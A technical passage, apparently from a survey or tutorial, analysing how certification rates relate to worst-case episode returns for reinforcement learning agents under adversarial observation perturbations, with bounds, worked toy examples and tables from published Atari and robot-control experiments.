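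With T = 1,000 and p = 0.98 there are 20 uncertified states per episode on average, and the union bound gives 20, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The actual share depends on how the uncertified states are grouped:

| Uncertified states in each exposed episode | Share of episodes exposed | Most that an attack can add to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | No limit |
| 100 | 20% | 20 percentage points |
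| 500 | 4% | 4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2 percentage points |

The certification rate is 0.98 in all four rows. In the first row, every episode has 20 uncertified states and the bound excludes nothing. In the last row, 2 per cent of the episodes are uncertified throughout and the rest are fully certified.

If states were uncertified independently, practically every episode would be exposed, since the chance of 1,000 certified states in a row would be 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real uncertified states come in runs, which lowers the share of exposed episodes by an amount that has to be measured.

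Bounding the added failures at 1 per cent from the certification rate p alone requires T(1 − p) ≤ 0.01. For T = 1,000, p must be at least 0.99999, which allows one uncertified state in 100,000. A test of 50 such episodes contains only 50,000 states, so a single uncertified state would lower the measured rate to 0.99998, below the target.

The rates that papers report for most games are too low for the union bound to limit the chance of failure over a full episode. With a certification rate of p, the bound is below 1 only for episodes shorter than 1/(1 − p) steps. For Zhang and colleagues' BankHeist agent, which has a rate of 0.984, that is about 62 decisions, or roughly four seconds of play at four frames per decision and 60 frames per second.

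### The share of fully certified episodes

Researchers can instead report the share of episodes in which every state was certified. This share is one minus the share of exposed episodes, so unlike the per-state rate, it can be used directly in the bound on failure. A researcher who has run the verifier on every state of 50 episodes can calculate it without running the verifier again.

The share comes from a sample, so it needs a confidence limit. The limit of 5.8 per cent after 50 fully certified episodes, worked out earlier, is one case of a general formula. With no exposed episode among n independent ones, the 95 per cent upper limit is

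1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. Getting it down to 1 per cent takes 299 episodes without an uncertified state, and getting it down to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. One exposed episode among 50 raises the limit to 9.1 per cent, and five raise it to about 20 per cent.

Counting states instead of episodes doesn't give a better limit. If 50 episodes of 1,000 steps are all certified and the 50,000 states are treated as independent, the limit on the share of uncertified states is about 0.006 per cent. Multiplying by T = 1,000 to convert this to a limit on episodes gives 6 per cent again.

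The Pong agent of Zhang and colleagues won all 50 games 21 to 0 with every action certified, which gives an informative limit on how often an attack could make it fail. A fully certified episode is identical with or without an attack, so it doesn't matter whether the 50 games were clean. If they were independent, then with 95 per cent confidence no attack of up to 1/255 per pixel could give the agent a return below 21 in more than 5.8 per cent of games. Its average return under any such attack would be at least 21 − 42 × 0.058, or about 18.6.

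That is a certified return of a kind, though one that holds at a chosen confidence and for one game.

### Weighing states by what they cost

The bounds so far treat every uncertified state as if an attack there could ruin the episode. A standard result of reinforcement learning theory, the performance difference lemma, makes it possible to give each state its own weight. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any two policies π̃ and π:

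J(π̃) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_π(s, a) ].

Here J is a policy's expected discounted return. The average is over the states π̃ visits, with later states discounted, and the actions it takes there. The advantage A_π(s, a) is the return from taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards, minus the return from following π from s onwards. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) gives a version for fixed-length episodes, which need no discounting.

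An attacked agent can be treated as a second policy, which takes in state s whatever action the agent takes on the false reading ν(s). Let π̃ be the clean policy and π the attacked one. Write V_ν(s) for the expected return from s with the adversary at work, and Q_ν(s, a) for the expected return if the agent takes a in s and the adversary is at work from the next step on. The cost of a state is then

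c_ν(s) = Q_ν(s, π̃(s)) − V_ν(s),

which is what the agent would gain if someone corrected its reading in s this once and the adversary then carried on as before. Along a clean episode, add V_ν(sₜ₊₁) to each reward and subtract V_ν(sₜ). These extra terms cancel in pairs, except for the first, and what is left is the clean return minus V_ν(s₁), the return under attack. On average, each term of the sum equals c_ν(sₜ). In a certified state the clean and attacked agents take the same action, so the cost there is 0. This leaves

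clean return − return under attack = E[ Σₜ c_ν(sₜ) · 1[ sₜ is uncertified ] ],

where the sum runs over the states of a clean episode. The lost return is therefore a sum over the same uncertified states that the certification rate counts, but each one enters with its cost instead of with a 1.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as a form of credit assignment, the problem of deciding which actions deserve credit for an outcome. Here the lemma divides the lost return among the steps. At a budget of 0.4 metres, the car's uncertified steps are 5, 6, 7 and 10, and the attack that drives it into the pillar cuts its return from 10 to 7. The attack doesn't change the readings at steps 5, 6 and 10, so the loss from each is 0. At step 7, the attacked car earns one more point before it crashes. If someone corrected the reading at that step,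 the car would steer away, pass the pillar and earn four points. The loss from step 7 is therefore 3, which is the entire drop in return.

The loss from a wrong action has to be calculated from returns under attack. With clean returns, a wrong action at step 7 would look harmless, because a car that goes straight once and then gets correct readings steers away at step 8 and clears the pillar. The car hits the pillar only if a second reading is also false.

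The lemma also applies with the two policies exchanged. It then uses the clean advantages, which are easier to estimate, but averages them over the states that the attacked agent visits. In the car's case all three points fall on step 8 at a gap of 1.7 metres, a state that no clean episode contains. So the calculation needs either the returns under attack or the states visited under attack, and clean episodes provide neither. Kakade and Langford noticed a similar mismatch in training, where a policy can look nearly optimal on the states it visits and still be far from optimal, because the best policy would visit other states.

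The worst adversary never helps the agent by reporting a false reading, because it is also allowed to report the correct one. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an adversary exists for any fixed policy and that its choice of reading needs to depend only on the current state.

The losses assigned to individual steps add up to the total loss, but they don't show how much certifying one step would gain. Suppose an agent earns a point per step for ten steps, and an adversary can end the episode at step 3 or step 8 before the agent collects that step's point. Under attack the return is 2, a loss of 8. Step 3 accounts for 5 of that loss, since an agent that survived it would collect the points for steps 3 to 7, and step 8 accounts for the other 3. Yet certifying step 8 alone would gain nothing, because the adversary would still end the episode at step 3.

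When all episodes have length T, the identity takes a simple form:

lost return = T(1 − p) × average cost of an uncertified state.

For the car, this is 10 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 3. A certification rate gives only the number of uncertified states. On average, the attack could remove none of the return or all of it, depending on whether the uncertified states are hazards and whether the adversary can force the fatal action there.

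### A bound over all states

The bound that Zhang and colleagues approximate with their training penalty is their Theorem 5. In full it reads:

largest loss from any starting state ≤ α · max over s, max over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ),

α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |R|.

D_TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the false reading and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the reward for a single step.

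The bound can be small for an agent whose action probabilities shift only slightly under a disturbance. A DQN agent always takes its highest-rated action, so the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The bound is then 0 if no reading can change the action in any state, and α otherwise. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. Discounted returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the return by more than 200. In the three-state environment, an attack on the best ordinary policy lowers its value from 100 to 0, while the theorem's bound on the loss is 19,802.

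So for a DQN, the theorem gives no guarantee if any state is changeable, even one the agent never visits, and a perfect guarantee otherwise. It takes the maximum over states so that the bound holds from every starting state.

The proof doesn't begin with a maximum. It rests on a result by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which limits the difference in return between two policies by the distance between their action probabilities, averaged over the states that one of them visits. Zhang and colleagues take the clean policy's states for this average and then replace it with the maximum. For a DQN, stopping one line earlier gives a bound in terms of a certification rate:

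lost return ≤ 2 · max |R| / (1 − γ)² · (1 − p),

where p now weights each state by its discount. This follows from the weighted sum too, since no cost can exceed 2 · max |R| / (1 − γ), the full range of returns. It is the union bound again, with 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps in the place of T. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between −1 and 1, a rate of 0.99 still allows a loss of 200, which is everything. A rate of 0.999 limits the loss to 20.

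The constant here differs slightly from α because of an apparent error. The result by Achiam and colleagues divides the first of two terms by 1 − γ, but the version that Zhang and colleagues copy omits this division. Restoring it changes 19,802 to 20,000. The difference is small, but it can make the published bound too low. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step until it takes a certain wrong action, and loses 1 point per step from then on. It never takes that action on a correct reading, but on a false reading it does so with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per step. The attack then lowers its expected return by 0.1998 points. The limit is 0.1980 under Theorem 5 and 0.2000 with the corrected constant.

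### Two corridors

Two small decision processes show how poorly the certification rate can predict an episode's outcome. An agent walks down a corridor for 1,000 steps and earns one point if it reaches the end. At each step it reads a single number and presses button A if the number is above 0 and button B otherwise. At step 500, A takes the agent through a gate and B ends the episode in failure. At every other step, both buttons move it one step forward. The attacker can change each reading by at most 0.1.

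In the first corridor, the true reading is 0.05 at the gate and 1 at every other step. A disturbance of 0.1 can't bring a reading of 1 down to 0, so 999 of the 1,000 states are certified and the rate is 0.999. At the gate, the adversary reports −0.05 and the agent presses B, so it never reaches the end under attack, although it always does without one.

In the second corridor the readings are reversed, with 1 at the gate and 0.05 everywhere else. The adversary can change the action at 999 steps, so the certification rate is 0.001. The attacked agent still always reaches the end, because the gate is certified and the actions at the other steps don't matter.

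For the first corridor the union bound gives 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the attack raises the failure rate from 0 to 1. No better bound is possible from T and p alone. As with the robot's detour, extra steps raise the certification rate without making the agent any safer. A rate of 0.99999 guarantees at most 1 per cent added failures over 1,000 steps, but a corridor with 100,000 steps and one such gate has the same rate, and the attack still succeeds every time.

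In both corridors, the gate is the only state where changing the action does any harm. A test that measures the outcome directly would rank the corridors correctly. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) presents a method for finding the largest budget at which no sequence of disturbances can lead the agent from its start to an unsafe state. The first corridor is safe by that measure only for budgets below 0.05, and the second is safe for any budget below 1.

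## How the worst outcome of an episode is estimated

The certification rate ranked the two corridors wrongly because it counts states, and an attacker wants to ruin the episode. The quantity that a rate has to be compared with is the worst-case return,

worst-case return(ε) = min over ν of E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ],

where ν runs over all adversaries that keep every false reading within the budget ε, and the average is over the randomness of the environment.

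For an Atari agent nobody can compute this number, so researchers approach it from two sides. Any attack that somebody has carried out gives a value at or above it, because the worst adversary does at least as much damage. A proof that no adversary can push the return below some level gives a value at or below it. (The examples with the car and the corridors are again invented, and the calculations on them follow from the definitions.)

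### Too many sequences to try

The first difficulty is finding which actions an adversary can cause at a single state by changing the agent's observation within the perturbation ball. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every network.

The second obstacle is the number of possible action sequences, which can reach mⁿ with n uncertified states and m possible actions in each. A 500-step episode at a certification rate of 0.97 has 15 uncertified states, so Pong's six actions allow up to 6¹⁵ sequences, about 470 billion. A simulator playing a million episodes per second would need more than five days to run them all. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the clean episode's count of 15, and n has to be the largest number of uncertified states on any path.

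The count exaggerates the difficulty when different sequences lead to the same states. In the second corridor, 999 of the 1,000 states are uncertified and there are two buttons, which makes 2⁹⁹⁹ sequences. But they all pass through the same 1,000 positions. Let Γ(s) be the set of actions that the adversary can force in state s. In an environment without randomness, the lowest return from s onwards is

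W(s) = min over a in Γ(s) of [ r(s, a) + W(s′) ],

where s′ is the state that follows. Someone who starts at the end of the corridor and works backwards needs about 2,000 evaluations of the bracket. The car is just as easy. At a budget of 0.4 metres the adversary can force nine different action sequences, which between them visit only 13 states. Eight of them return 10 and one returns 7, so the worst-case return is 7.

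In an Atari game, trajectories that split seldom reach the same state again. If a changed action puts the paddle a few pixels lower, every later frame may differ, and the calculation has to treat each one as a new state.

### Attacks

The estimate that takes the least computation comes from attacking the agent and recording its return. PGD needs the network and the current observation, and a ten-step attack adds roughly ten forward and backward passes through the network for each decision. Apart from sampling error, the resulting return can't be below the worst case, but we can't tell from the attack how far above it is.

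PGD only tries to change the action, which is a poor strategy against the car. With a budget of 0.4 metres, the first chance to change an action comes at step 5, where the true gap is 2.3 metres. The attack lowers the observed gap to 1.9 metres, the car steers away from the wall, and the true gap grows to 3.1 metres. The next chance comes at step 10, after the pillar, so the car's return is 10. The adversary that causes the crash does nothing at steps 5 and 6 and attacks at step 7.

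Planning ahead can make an attack stronger. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked their robot-control agents in two ways at a budget of 0.075. The first attack, known as MAD, looks for the sensor reading that moves the agent's action furthest from the correct one. The second uses a learned model of the robot's movement to simulate three steps ahead, and looks for the reading that throws the robot furthest off course. On the walking robot Walker2D, the return fell from 5,252 to 4,475 under the first attack and to 4,350 under the second. On the one-legged Hopper, the first attack did more damage, with a return of 3,252 compared with 3,439 under the second. Each number is an upper bound on the worst-case return, so the lower one is the better estimate, and running both attacks is useful even if both are weak.

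The most harmful sequence of disturbances can also be learned. The agent's network is fixed during the test, so an adversary can treat the agent as part of the environment and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward reversed. Wu and colleagues describe two methods that do this. ATLA trains a second agent whose actions are the disturbances. If the original agent reads 84 × 84 greyscale images, the second agent must choose 7,056 numbers at every step. PA-AD first learns which change in the agent's behaviour would do the most harm, then searches for a disturbance that produces this change, which leaves far less to learn.

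Learned adversaries are trained to cause the worst outcome of an episode, but training can fail to find it. If the adversary never learns to wait until step 7, the car looks more robust than it is.

### Every action the verifier cannot exclude

A verifier makes it possible to approach from below. Oikarinen and colleagues define the absolute worst-case reward (AWC), which comes from the following search.

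1. In the current state, compute a lower and an upper bound on each action's estimate over all readings in the ball.
2. Keep every action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest of the lower bounds.
3. Take each of these actions in a separate copy of the game, and repeat the first two steps in each state that follows.
4. When every branch has ended, report the smallest total reward.

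Suppose the bounds for three actions are [1.6, 2.3], [0.9, 1.7] and [0.2, 1.5]. The highest lower bound is 1.6, so the first two actions stay, since their upper bounds are above it. The third drops out because its upper bound is only 1.5, and no reading can make its value higher than the first action's.

The list contains every action the adversary can force, and it may contain others because the bounds are loose. The search therefore covers every episode an adversary could bring about and perhaps others, so the lowest return it finds is at or below the worst-case return.

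The minimum found by the search can lie well below the true worst-case return. For example, no attack with a budget of 0.2 metres lowers the car's return of 10. But the loose verifier from earlier, which certifies a state only if the true radius is at least twice the budget, can't rule out the car going straight at gaps of 1.9 and 1.7 metres, so a search that relies on it gives 7.

Oikarinen and colleagues add that AWC is a lower bound only if the policy and the environment are both deterministic. In a random environment, the search samples only one outcome of each action, and a harmful action may happen to turn out well. If the simulator lets the researcher fix all random draws beforehand, such as the car's gusts, the search gives the lowest return that an adversary who knows those draws in advance could cause. This adversary can do at least as much harm as one who doesn't know them, so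 the average of AWC over many sets of draws is again at or below the worst-case return, apart from sampling error.

The computation required deters people from running the search, since the number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Oikarinen and colleagues ran it only on the opening of Freeway, up to the first point or the 80th frame.

### One path through the tree

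For whole games they propose the greedy worst-case reward (GWC), which follows a single branch. The first two steps are the same as above. Then the agent takes the action on the list that has the lowest estimate on the undisturbed observation (or the lowest probability, for an A3C agent) and collects the reward. This repeats until the episode ends, and GWC is the total reward. In the example with three actions, if the estimates are 1.95, 1.30 and 0.85, the agent takes the second action, because the third isn't on the list. GWC needs one run of the verifier per step, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the episode, and the simulator doesn't need to save or restore its state.

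GWC can be higher or lower than the true worst outcome, so it is not a bound in either direction. It can be too high because the action with the lowest estimate at one step may not lead to the worst outcome for the episode. At step 5, with a budget of 0.4 metres, the car could go straight or steer away. Its policy is to go straight, so its estimate for steering away must be lower. GWC therefore selects steering away, as the simple attack did, and gives 10. GWC can be too low because the verifier may fail to rule out an action that no disturbance could produce.

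| Estimate | What it needs from the simulator | Position relative to the worst-case return | Car at 0.4 m (worst case 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attack | One ordinary run | At or above | 10 |
| AWC | Saved copies, no randomness | At or below | 7 |
| GWC | One ordinary run | Either side | 10 |

Sampling noise adds to this. In RoadRunner, a RADIAL-trained DQN had a GWC of 45,770 at a budget of 1/255, which is higher than its clean return of 44,495, even though the worst case can't exceed the clean return. The standard errors were 1,622 and 1,165, so the difference is no more than chance.

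On the opening of Freeway, where AWC was feasible to compute, the two estimates nearly always agreed. Oikarinen and colleagues computed the share of episodes in which the agent still scored its first point, for five budgets from 1.0 to 1.5 (presumably in units of 1/255). At budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, GWC matched AWC in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4 it matched in 37 episodes out of 40, and in the other three the agent scored under GWC but not under AWC. This is some evidence for the greedy estimate, but the test is easy, because an episode that ends at the first point leaves little room for a trap like the one beside the pillar, where the adversary must take harmless actions for a while to reach a harmful one.

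### An A3C agent in Pong

Two estimates of an agent's worst outcome can differ by the full range of possible scores. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a Pong agent with ordinary A3C, without a robustness penalty. At a budget of 1/255, it won every game 21 to 0 under the PGD attack, but its GWC was −21.0, the lowest possible score.

AWC searches the greedy branch along with all the others, so it can't exceed GWC when both use the same verifier and random draws. Here GWC is −21, so AWC would have to be −21 as well. Even if the exhaustive search were computationally feasible, it would only return the lowest score the rules of Pong allow.

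The low figure probably comes from loose bounds and has little to do with disturbances of 1/255. The agent's certification rate was 0.000. In a network trained without regard to the verifier, the bounds widen from layer to layer, and by the last layer the list of possible actions may well contain all six. GWC would then pick the action the agent ranks lowest at every step, and an agent that plays this way will lose at Pong however small the disturbance.

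The high figure is also doubtful, because the attack only tries to change actions, and a learned adversary might find a sequence that makes the agent lose points. The agent kept its 21 points at a budget of 3/255 but scored −17.85 at 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues offer two reasons for its resistance to small disturbances. Its network contains max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest number in each small patch and so ignore many small changes, and A3C trains with more random actions, which accustoms the agent to an occasional wrong move. Both reasons are plausible, but neither narrows the range between the low and high figures. In BankHeist, the same type of agent had a PGD return of 1,102.5 and a GWC of 0.5.

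The worst-case return of this agent in Pong at 1/255 could be anything until a tighter verifier or a stronger attack narrows the range.

### Letting the budget grow

Wu and colleagues built a search that finds the lower bound for many budgets in a single run. It works on the smoothed agent, which averages its estimates over noisy copies of the observation. In each state, their finer certificate gives the budget at which the adversary can first force the second-best action, the third-best, and so on. The search starts at a budget of zero, where only the clean episode is possible, and queues every alternative action it passes, sorted by the budget that action requires. It then raises the budget to the next value in the queue, follows the new branches to their ends, queues the alternatives it meets there, and records the lowest return so far.

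With an exact verifier, the search on the car runs like this.

1. At budget 0 the car drives its clean episode, with a return of 10. The cheapest alternatives in the queue are at steps 6 and 7, and each requires an error of 0.1 metres.
2. At 0.1 the search tries both. Steering away at step 6 leads to a safe episode. Going straight at step 7 takes the car to a gap of 1.7 metres, where it steers away and also survives. The alternative there, to go straight again, requires an error of 0.3 and joins the queue.
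3. At 0.3 the search takes this action. The car hits the pillar, and the lowest return drops to 7.

The output is a staircase, with a certified return of 10 below 0.3 metres and 7 from there up to 0.4, where we stop.

The search saves time by storing the states it has already visited. If no reward is negative, it can also drop a branch as soon as the reward collected there reaches the lowest return found so far, because the branch can't end below that. To use this in a game with negative points, Wu and colleagues changed the scoring so that a lost ball no longer subtracts a point. (Their text gives Freeway as the game, but only Pong has a ball.) The certified number for such a game therefore counts the points the agent wins but not the points it loses.

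The search works only in a deterministic environment that can return to an earlier state, and its result applies to one starting state. Each run took between a few hours and five days, even though the episodes were only 200 steps long. Wu and colleagues cut the episodes to 10 steps in CartPole, the game of balancing a pole on a cart, and in the driving simulator Highway.

The best results came from Freeway. A smoothed RADIAL agent with noise σ = 0.75 was guaranteed to earn at least 2 points in its 200 steps against any disturbance of Euclidean length up to 1.2 per step. With σ = 1.0, the guarantee was 1 point. In Pong, the search could certify a return above zero only with little noise and for a small range of disturbance budgets.

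Over a wide range of budgets, the certified return equaled the return under a PGD attack from the same start. The certified return is a lower bound on the worst-case return and the attacked return is an upper bound, so when the two are equal, they give the worst-case return exactly. This is the only one of these estimates for which the worst outcome is known, and it covers only one start and 200 steps.

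However, that certainty depends on sampling. Every smoothed certificate has a chance α of being wrong, and Wu and colleagues give the confidence in the whole search as (1 − α)ᴺ, where N is the number of states in which an attack is possible. At their α of 0.05, the confidence is 60 per cent for N = 10 and 0.6 per cent for N = 100. They consider N small in practice because an attacker can usually disturb only a few steps, but they define the adversary as able to disturb every step. At 2 to 9 seconds per state, a search that runs for four days examines tens of thousands of states. A much smaller α would solve this problem.

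The same idea is simpler to apply to safety, because there is no return to add up. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* looks for a safe budget, which can be found with a search tree. Each path to a crash is possible only if the budget is at least as large as the largest single error the path requires. The agent is therefore safe for any budget below the smallest of these values over all paths. At small budgets, the car has one path to the pillar. That path requires an error of 0.1 metres at step 7 and 0.3 metres at step 8, so the car is safe for any budget below 0.3 metres. This threshold is more informative about the danger than the certification rate of 0.6 at 0.4 metres.

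### Noise over whole episodes

The search follows individual decisions. An alternative method runs the agent through many complete episodes with noisy observations and estimates how much a disturbance could change the results. This method only needs a simulator that runs, and it also works when the environment is random.

Wu and colleagues give two bounds of this type. At each step the agent adds one random draw of Gaussian noise to its observation and acts on the result. A disturbance of length ε at each of H steps has a total length of ε√H when one treats the whole episode as a single long observation. If returns lie between J_min and J_max, the average return under attack is at least

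average noisy return − (J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√H / σ.

For 500 steps and a disturbance one twentieth the size of the noise (ε = 0.05σ), the bound subtracts 89 per cent of the range of returns, or 37 of the 42 points in Pong. Wu and colleagues themselves consider this bound too loose for any practical use.

Their second bound concerns the median, or any other percentile p. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without it, where

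p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H / σ ).

In the same example, p = 0.5 gives p′ = 0.13. If 13 per cent of the noisy episodes return less than 15 points and the rest return more, then the median under attack is at least 15. This bound no longer depends on the range of possible returns, but it fails when ε is too large. As ε grows, p′ shrinks, and once p′ is below about 0.0003, even the lowest of 10,000 sampled returns is not low enough to serve as a bound at 95 per cent confidence. For 500 steps, this happens at ε ≈ 0.15σ, so covering a change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 picture would require σ to exceed 2. Some Freeway agents can still play with that much noise, but it is far above the values that suit Pong.

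Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that both proofs assume the adversary fixes its disturbances before the episode. Kumar and colleagues removed this assumption in work on policy smoothing that appeared at about the same time. They limit the total length of all disturbances in the episode to a budget B, and prove that an adversary who adapts can do no more harm than one who puts the entire budget into a single number in the first observation. It follows that if a noisy episode reaches a given return with probability θ, it still does so under attack with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(θ) − B/σ).

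Suppose an agent's noisy episodes can return only 200 points or 50, and 90 per cent of them return 200. The average is 185. At B = 0.2σ, the probability of 200 points is at least Φ(1.28 − 0.2), or 0.86, so the average under attack is at least 179.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, replace the thresholds with a calculation on the average itself. Let p be the distribution of noisy episodes without an attack and q the distribution with one. A limited disturbance can only move q a limited distance from p. They measure this distance with an f-divergence D, a family of measures that each use a convex function f to compare the probabilities of the same episode under q and p. If D is at most ρ, the average return J under attack is at least

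max over ν > 0 and η of { η − νρ − ν · E_p[ f\*( (η − J)/ν ) ] },

where f\*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over all y > 0. The adversary has disappeared from this expression. What remains is an average over noisy episodes without an attack, which anyone can sample.

Any choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, and the best choice gives the highest. Mu and colleagues therefore play 1,000 noisy episodes to find good values of ν and η, then 10,000 new ones to estimate the average. They subtract an allowance so that the bound holds with 99 per cent confidence.

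The quality of the result depends on the measure of distance. For disturbances whose absolute changes have a limited sum, they use the total variation distance, which for Gaussian noise shifted by B is 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1. The paper's formula has the −1 inside Φ, which can't be right, since the distance would then be 0.32 with no disturbance. At B = 0.2σ the distance is 0.08. In the example, an adversary who could move 8 per cent of the probability from 200 points to 50 would lower the average from 185 to 173. For Euclidean disturbances they use another member of the family, the hockey-stick divergence, which gives the bounds of Kumar and colleagues as a special case.

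In the experiments, their certified returns were higher than those of Kumar and colleagues at larger budgets, most clearly in Freeway, and the gap narrowed as the noise grew. In CartPole, the calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 for the older method. In Freeway, both took about 0.03 seconds. These times almost certainly do not include playing 11,000 episodes, which is most of the computation.

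Mu and colleagues also write that Wu and colleagues' methods can handle only adversaries that don't adapt. This is true of the two bounds from noisy episodes, but the search over budgets also covers adaptive adversaries because it includes every action available to the adversary in every state it reaches.

An average can hide a disaster, and someone who runs a power plant may not care that the other 86 per cent of episodes went well. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends the ReCePS calculation to the exponential utility

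(1/β) · log E[ exp(βJ) ],

which for small β is close to the average return plus β/2 times its variance. With a negative β, a wide spread of returns counts against the agent. In the example with 200 and 50 points, β = −0.01 gives a utility of 170 without an attack, compared with an average of 185. If the probability of 200 points falls to 0.86, the utility is 160. The assumptions are the same as for ReCePS, with a smoothed agent, one budget for the whole episode and nothing required of the simulator beyond sampling.

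The experiments covered standard control tasks and a problem of when to replace a machine, and they also varied how cautious the agents were during training. Cautious agents generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained to maximize average return, especially at large budgets. Past a certain point, more caution lowered the bounds because the agents acted too conservatively to earn much reward.

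None of these bounds is directly comparable with a certification rate. The rate uses a budget for each step, usually per pixel, while Kumar's, Mu's and the risk-sensitive bounds use one for the entire episode. A per-step budget e over H steps fits into an episode budget of e√H, so for 500 steps the episode budget has to be about 22 times as large. The bounds also apply to a different agent, the policy that acts on noisy observations.

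### A model instead of a simulator

A simulator moves one state forward at a time. If the environment's equations are known, one can pass a whole set of states through them at once and track its bounds, as interval bound propagation does with a set of observations in a network. The resulting bounds hold for every adversary within the budget and can also cover a range of starting states, which the search can't.

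Storing only the edges of the interval makes the bound looser with every step. In the car example with a budget of 0.25 metres, the true gap at step 6 is 2.1 metres. The adversary can force either action, so the gap at step 7 is 1.9 or 2.9 metres. The method records the interval from 1.9 to 2.9, which becomes 1.7 to about 3.05 one step later. The real gap is then 1.7 or 2.7 metres, and both are safe, because at 1.7 an error of 0.25 is too small to stop the car from steering away. But the interval also contains a gap of 1.75 metres, from which the adversary could send the car into the pillar. The certified return is therefore 7, although the worst-case return is 10. Splitting the interval in two would fix this, but enough splitting turns the method back into the search.

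Errors in a model learned from data can also make a certificate false for the real car, even if it is correct for the model. Suppose the crosswind is 0.2 metres per step in the model and 0.25 in reality. After eight steps the real car may be 0.4 metres closer to the wall than the model predicts. If the largest possible error per step is known, widening the interval by that much at each step keeps the certificate valid but makes it even looser.

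## Whether agents with higher rates do better under attack

Estimating the worst outcome of an episode takes far more computation than a certification rate, so it would be convenient if the rate could take its place. For that to work, agents with high rates would have to lose little when someone disturbs their observations, and agents with low rates would have to lose more. A few papers print the rate next to the return under attack, which makes a rough check possible. They date from 2020 to 2024, so they are a record of how agents of that period behaved. (The percentages of loss and the correlations below follow from the printed figures and don't appear in the papers.)

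### One agent in two papers

Zhang et al. and Oikarinen et al. both tested the SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation, using a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. Zhang et al. ran 50 episodes per game and Oikarinen et al. ran 20.

| Game | Rate, Zhang and colleagues | Rate, Oikarinen and colleagues | Clean return (same order) | Return under attack (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
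| Freeway | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 0.984 | 0.976 | 1,235 / 1,238 | 1,232 / 1,237 |
| RoadRunner | 0.475 | 0.602 | 44,638 / 45,870 | 44,732 / 44,300 |

The returns agree closely, but the certification rates in RoadRunner don't. By either rate, between 40 and 53 per cent of the agent's decisions lacked a certificate, yet the attack did no damage distinguishable from chance. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the attack from 10 steps to 50, the RoadRunner return stayed at 44,678.

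Every other agent with a reported rate has a rate of 0.0. The DQNs that trained on attacked frames half of the time lost practically everything in all four games. The SA-DQNs trained with PGD lost nothing in Pong, 19 per cent in BankHeist, 30 per cent in Freeway and 40 per cent in RoadRunner. Losses among the agents with a rate of 0.0 therefore ranged from nothing to practically everything, while the four agents with rates of 0.475 or more lost nothing measurable. With so few agents in between, these results can't show whether the loss shrinks as the rate rises.

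### Twenty-five agents

Oikarinen and colleagues tested a wider range of agents, including ordinary DQN and A3C agents, the SA-DQN, and both versions of RADIAL. In the table below, "bound" is the RADIAL version that minimises an upper bound on the training loss, and "overlap" is the one that uses the overlap loss.

To compare games with different scoring, define the relative loss as

loss = (clean return − return under attack) / (clean return − lowest possible return).

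The lowest possible return is −21 in Pong and 0 in the other three games. If the agent scored more under attack than without it, the loss counts as 0. "Greedy" is the greedy worst-case reward, and all figures are for a budget of 1/255.

| Game | Agent | Rate | Clean | PGD | Greedy | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN (overlap) | 0.981 | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 | 0% |
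| | SA-DQN | 0.976 | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,196.5 | 0.05% |
| | RADIAL-DQN (bound) | 0.814 | 1,318.5 | 1,268.5 | 1,232.5 | 3.8% |
| | RADIAL-A3C (overlap) | 0.718 | 1,036.5 | 975.0 | 851.5 | 5.9% |
| | RADIAL-A3C (bound) | 0.627 | 760.0 | 704.5 | 445.5 | 7.3% |
| | A3C | 0.000 | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| | DQN | 0.000 | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 97.8% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 1.000 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0% |
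| | RADIAL-DQN (bound) | 1.000 | 21.75 | 21.75 | 21.75 | 0% |
| | RADIAL-DQN (overlap) | 0.998 | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 | 0% |
| | DQN | 0.000 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 1.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| | RADIAL-A3C (bound) | 0.982 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 0% |
| | RADIAL-DQN (bound) | 0.950 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 2.45 | 0% |
| | RADIAL-DQN (overlap) | 0.894 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| | RADIAL-A3C (overlap) | 0.755 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
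| | A3C | 0.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
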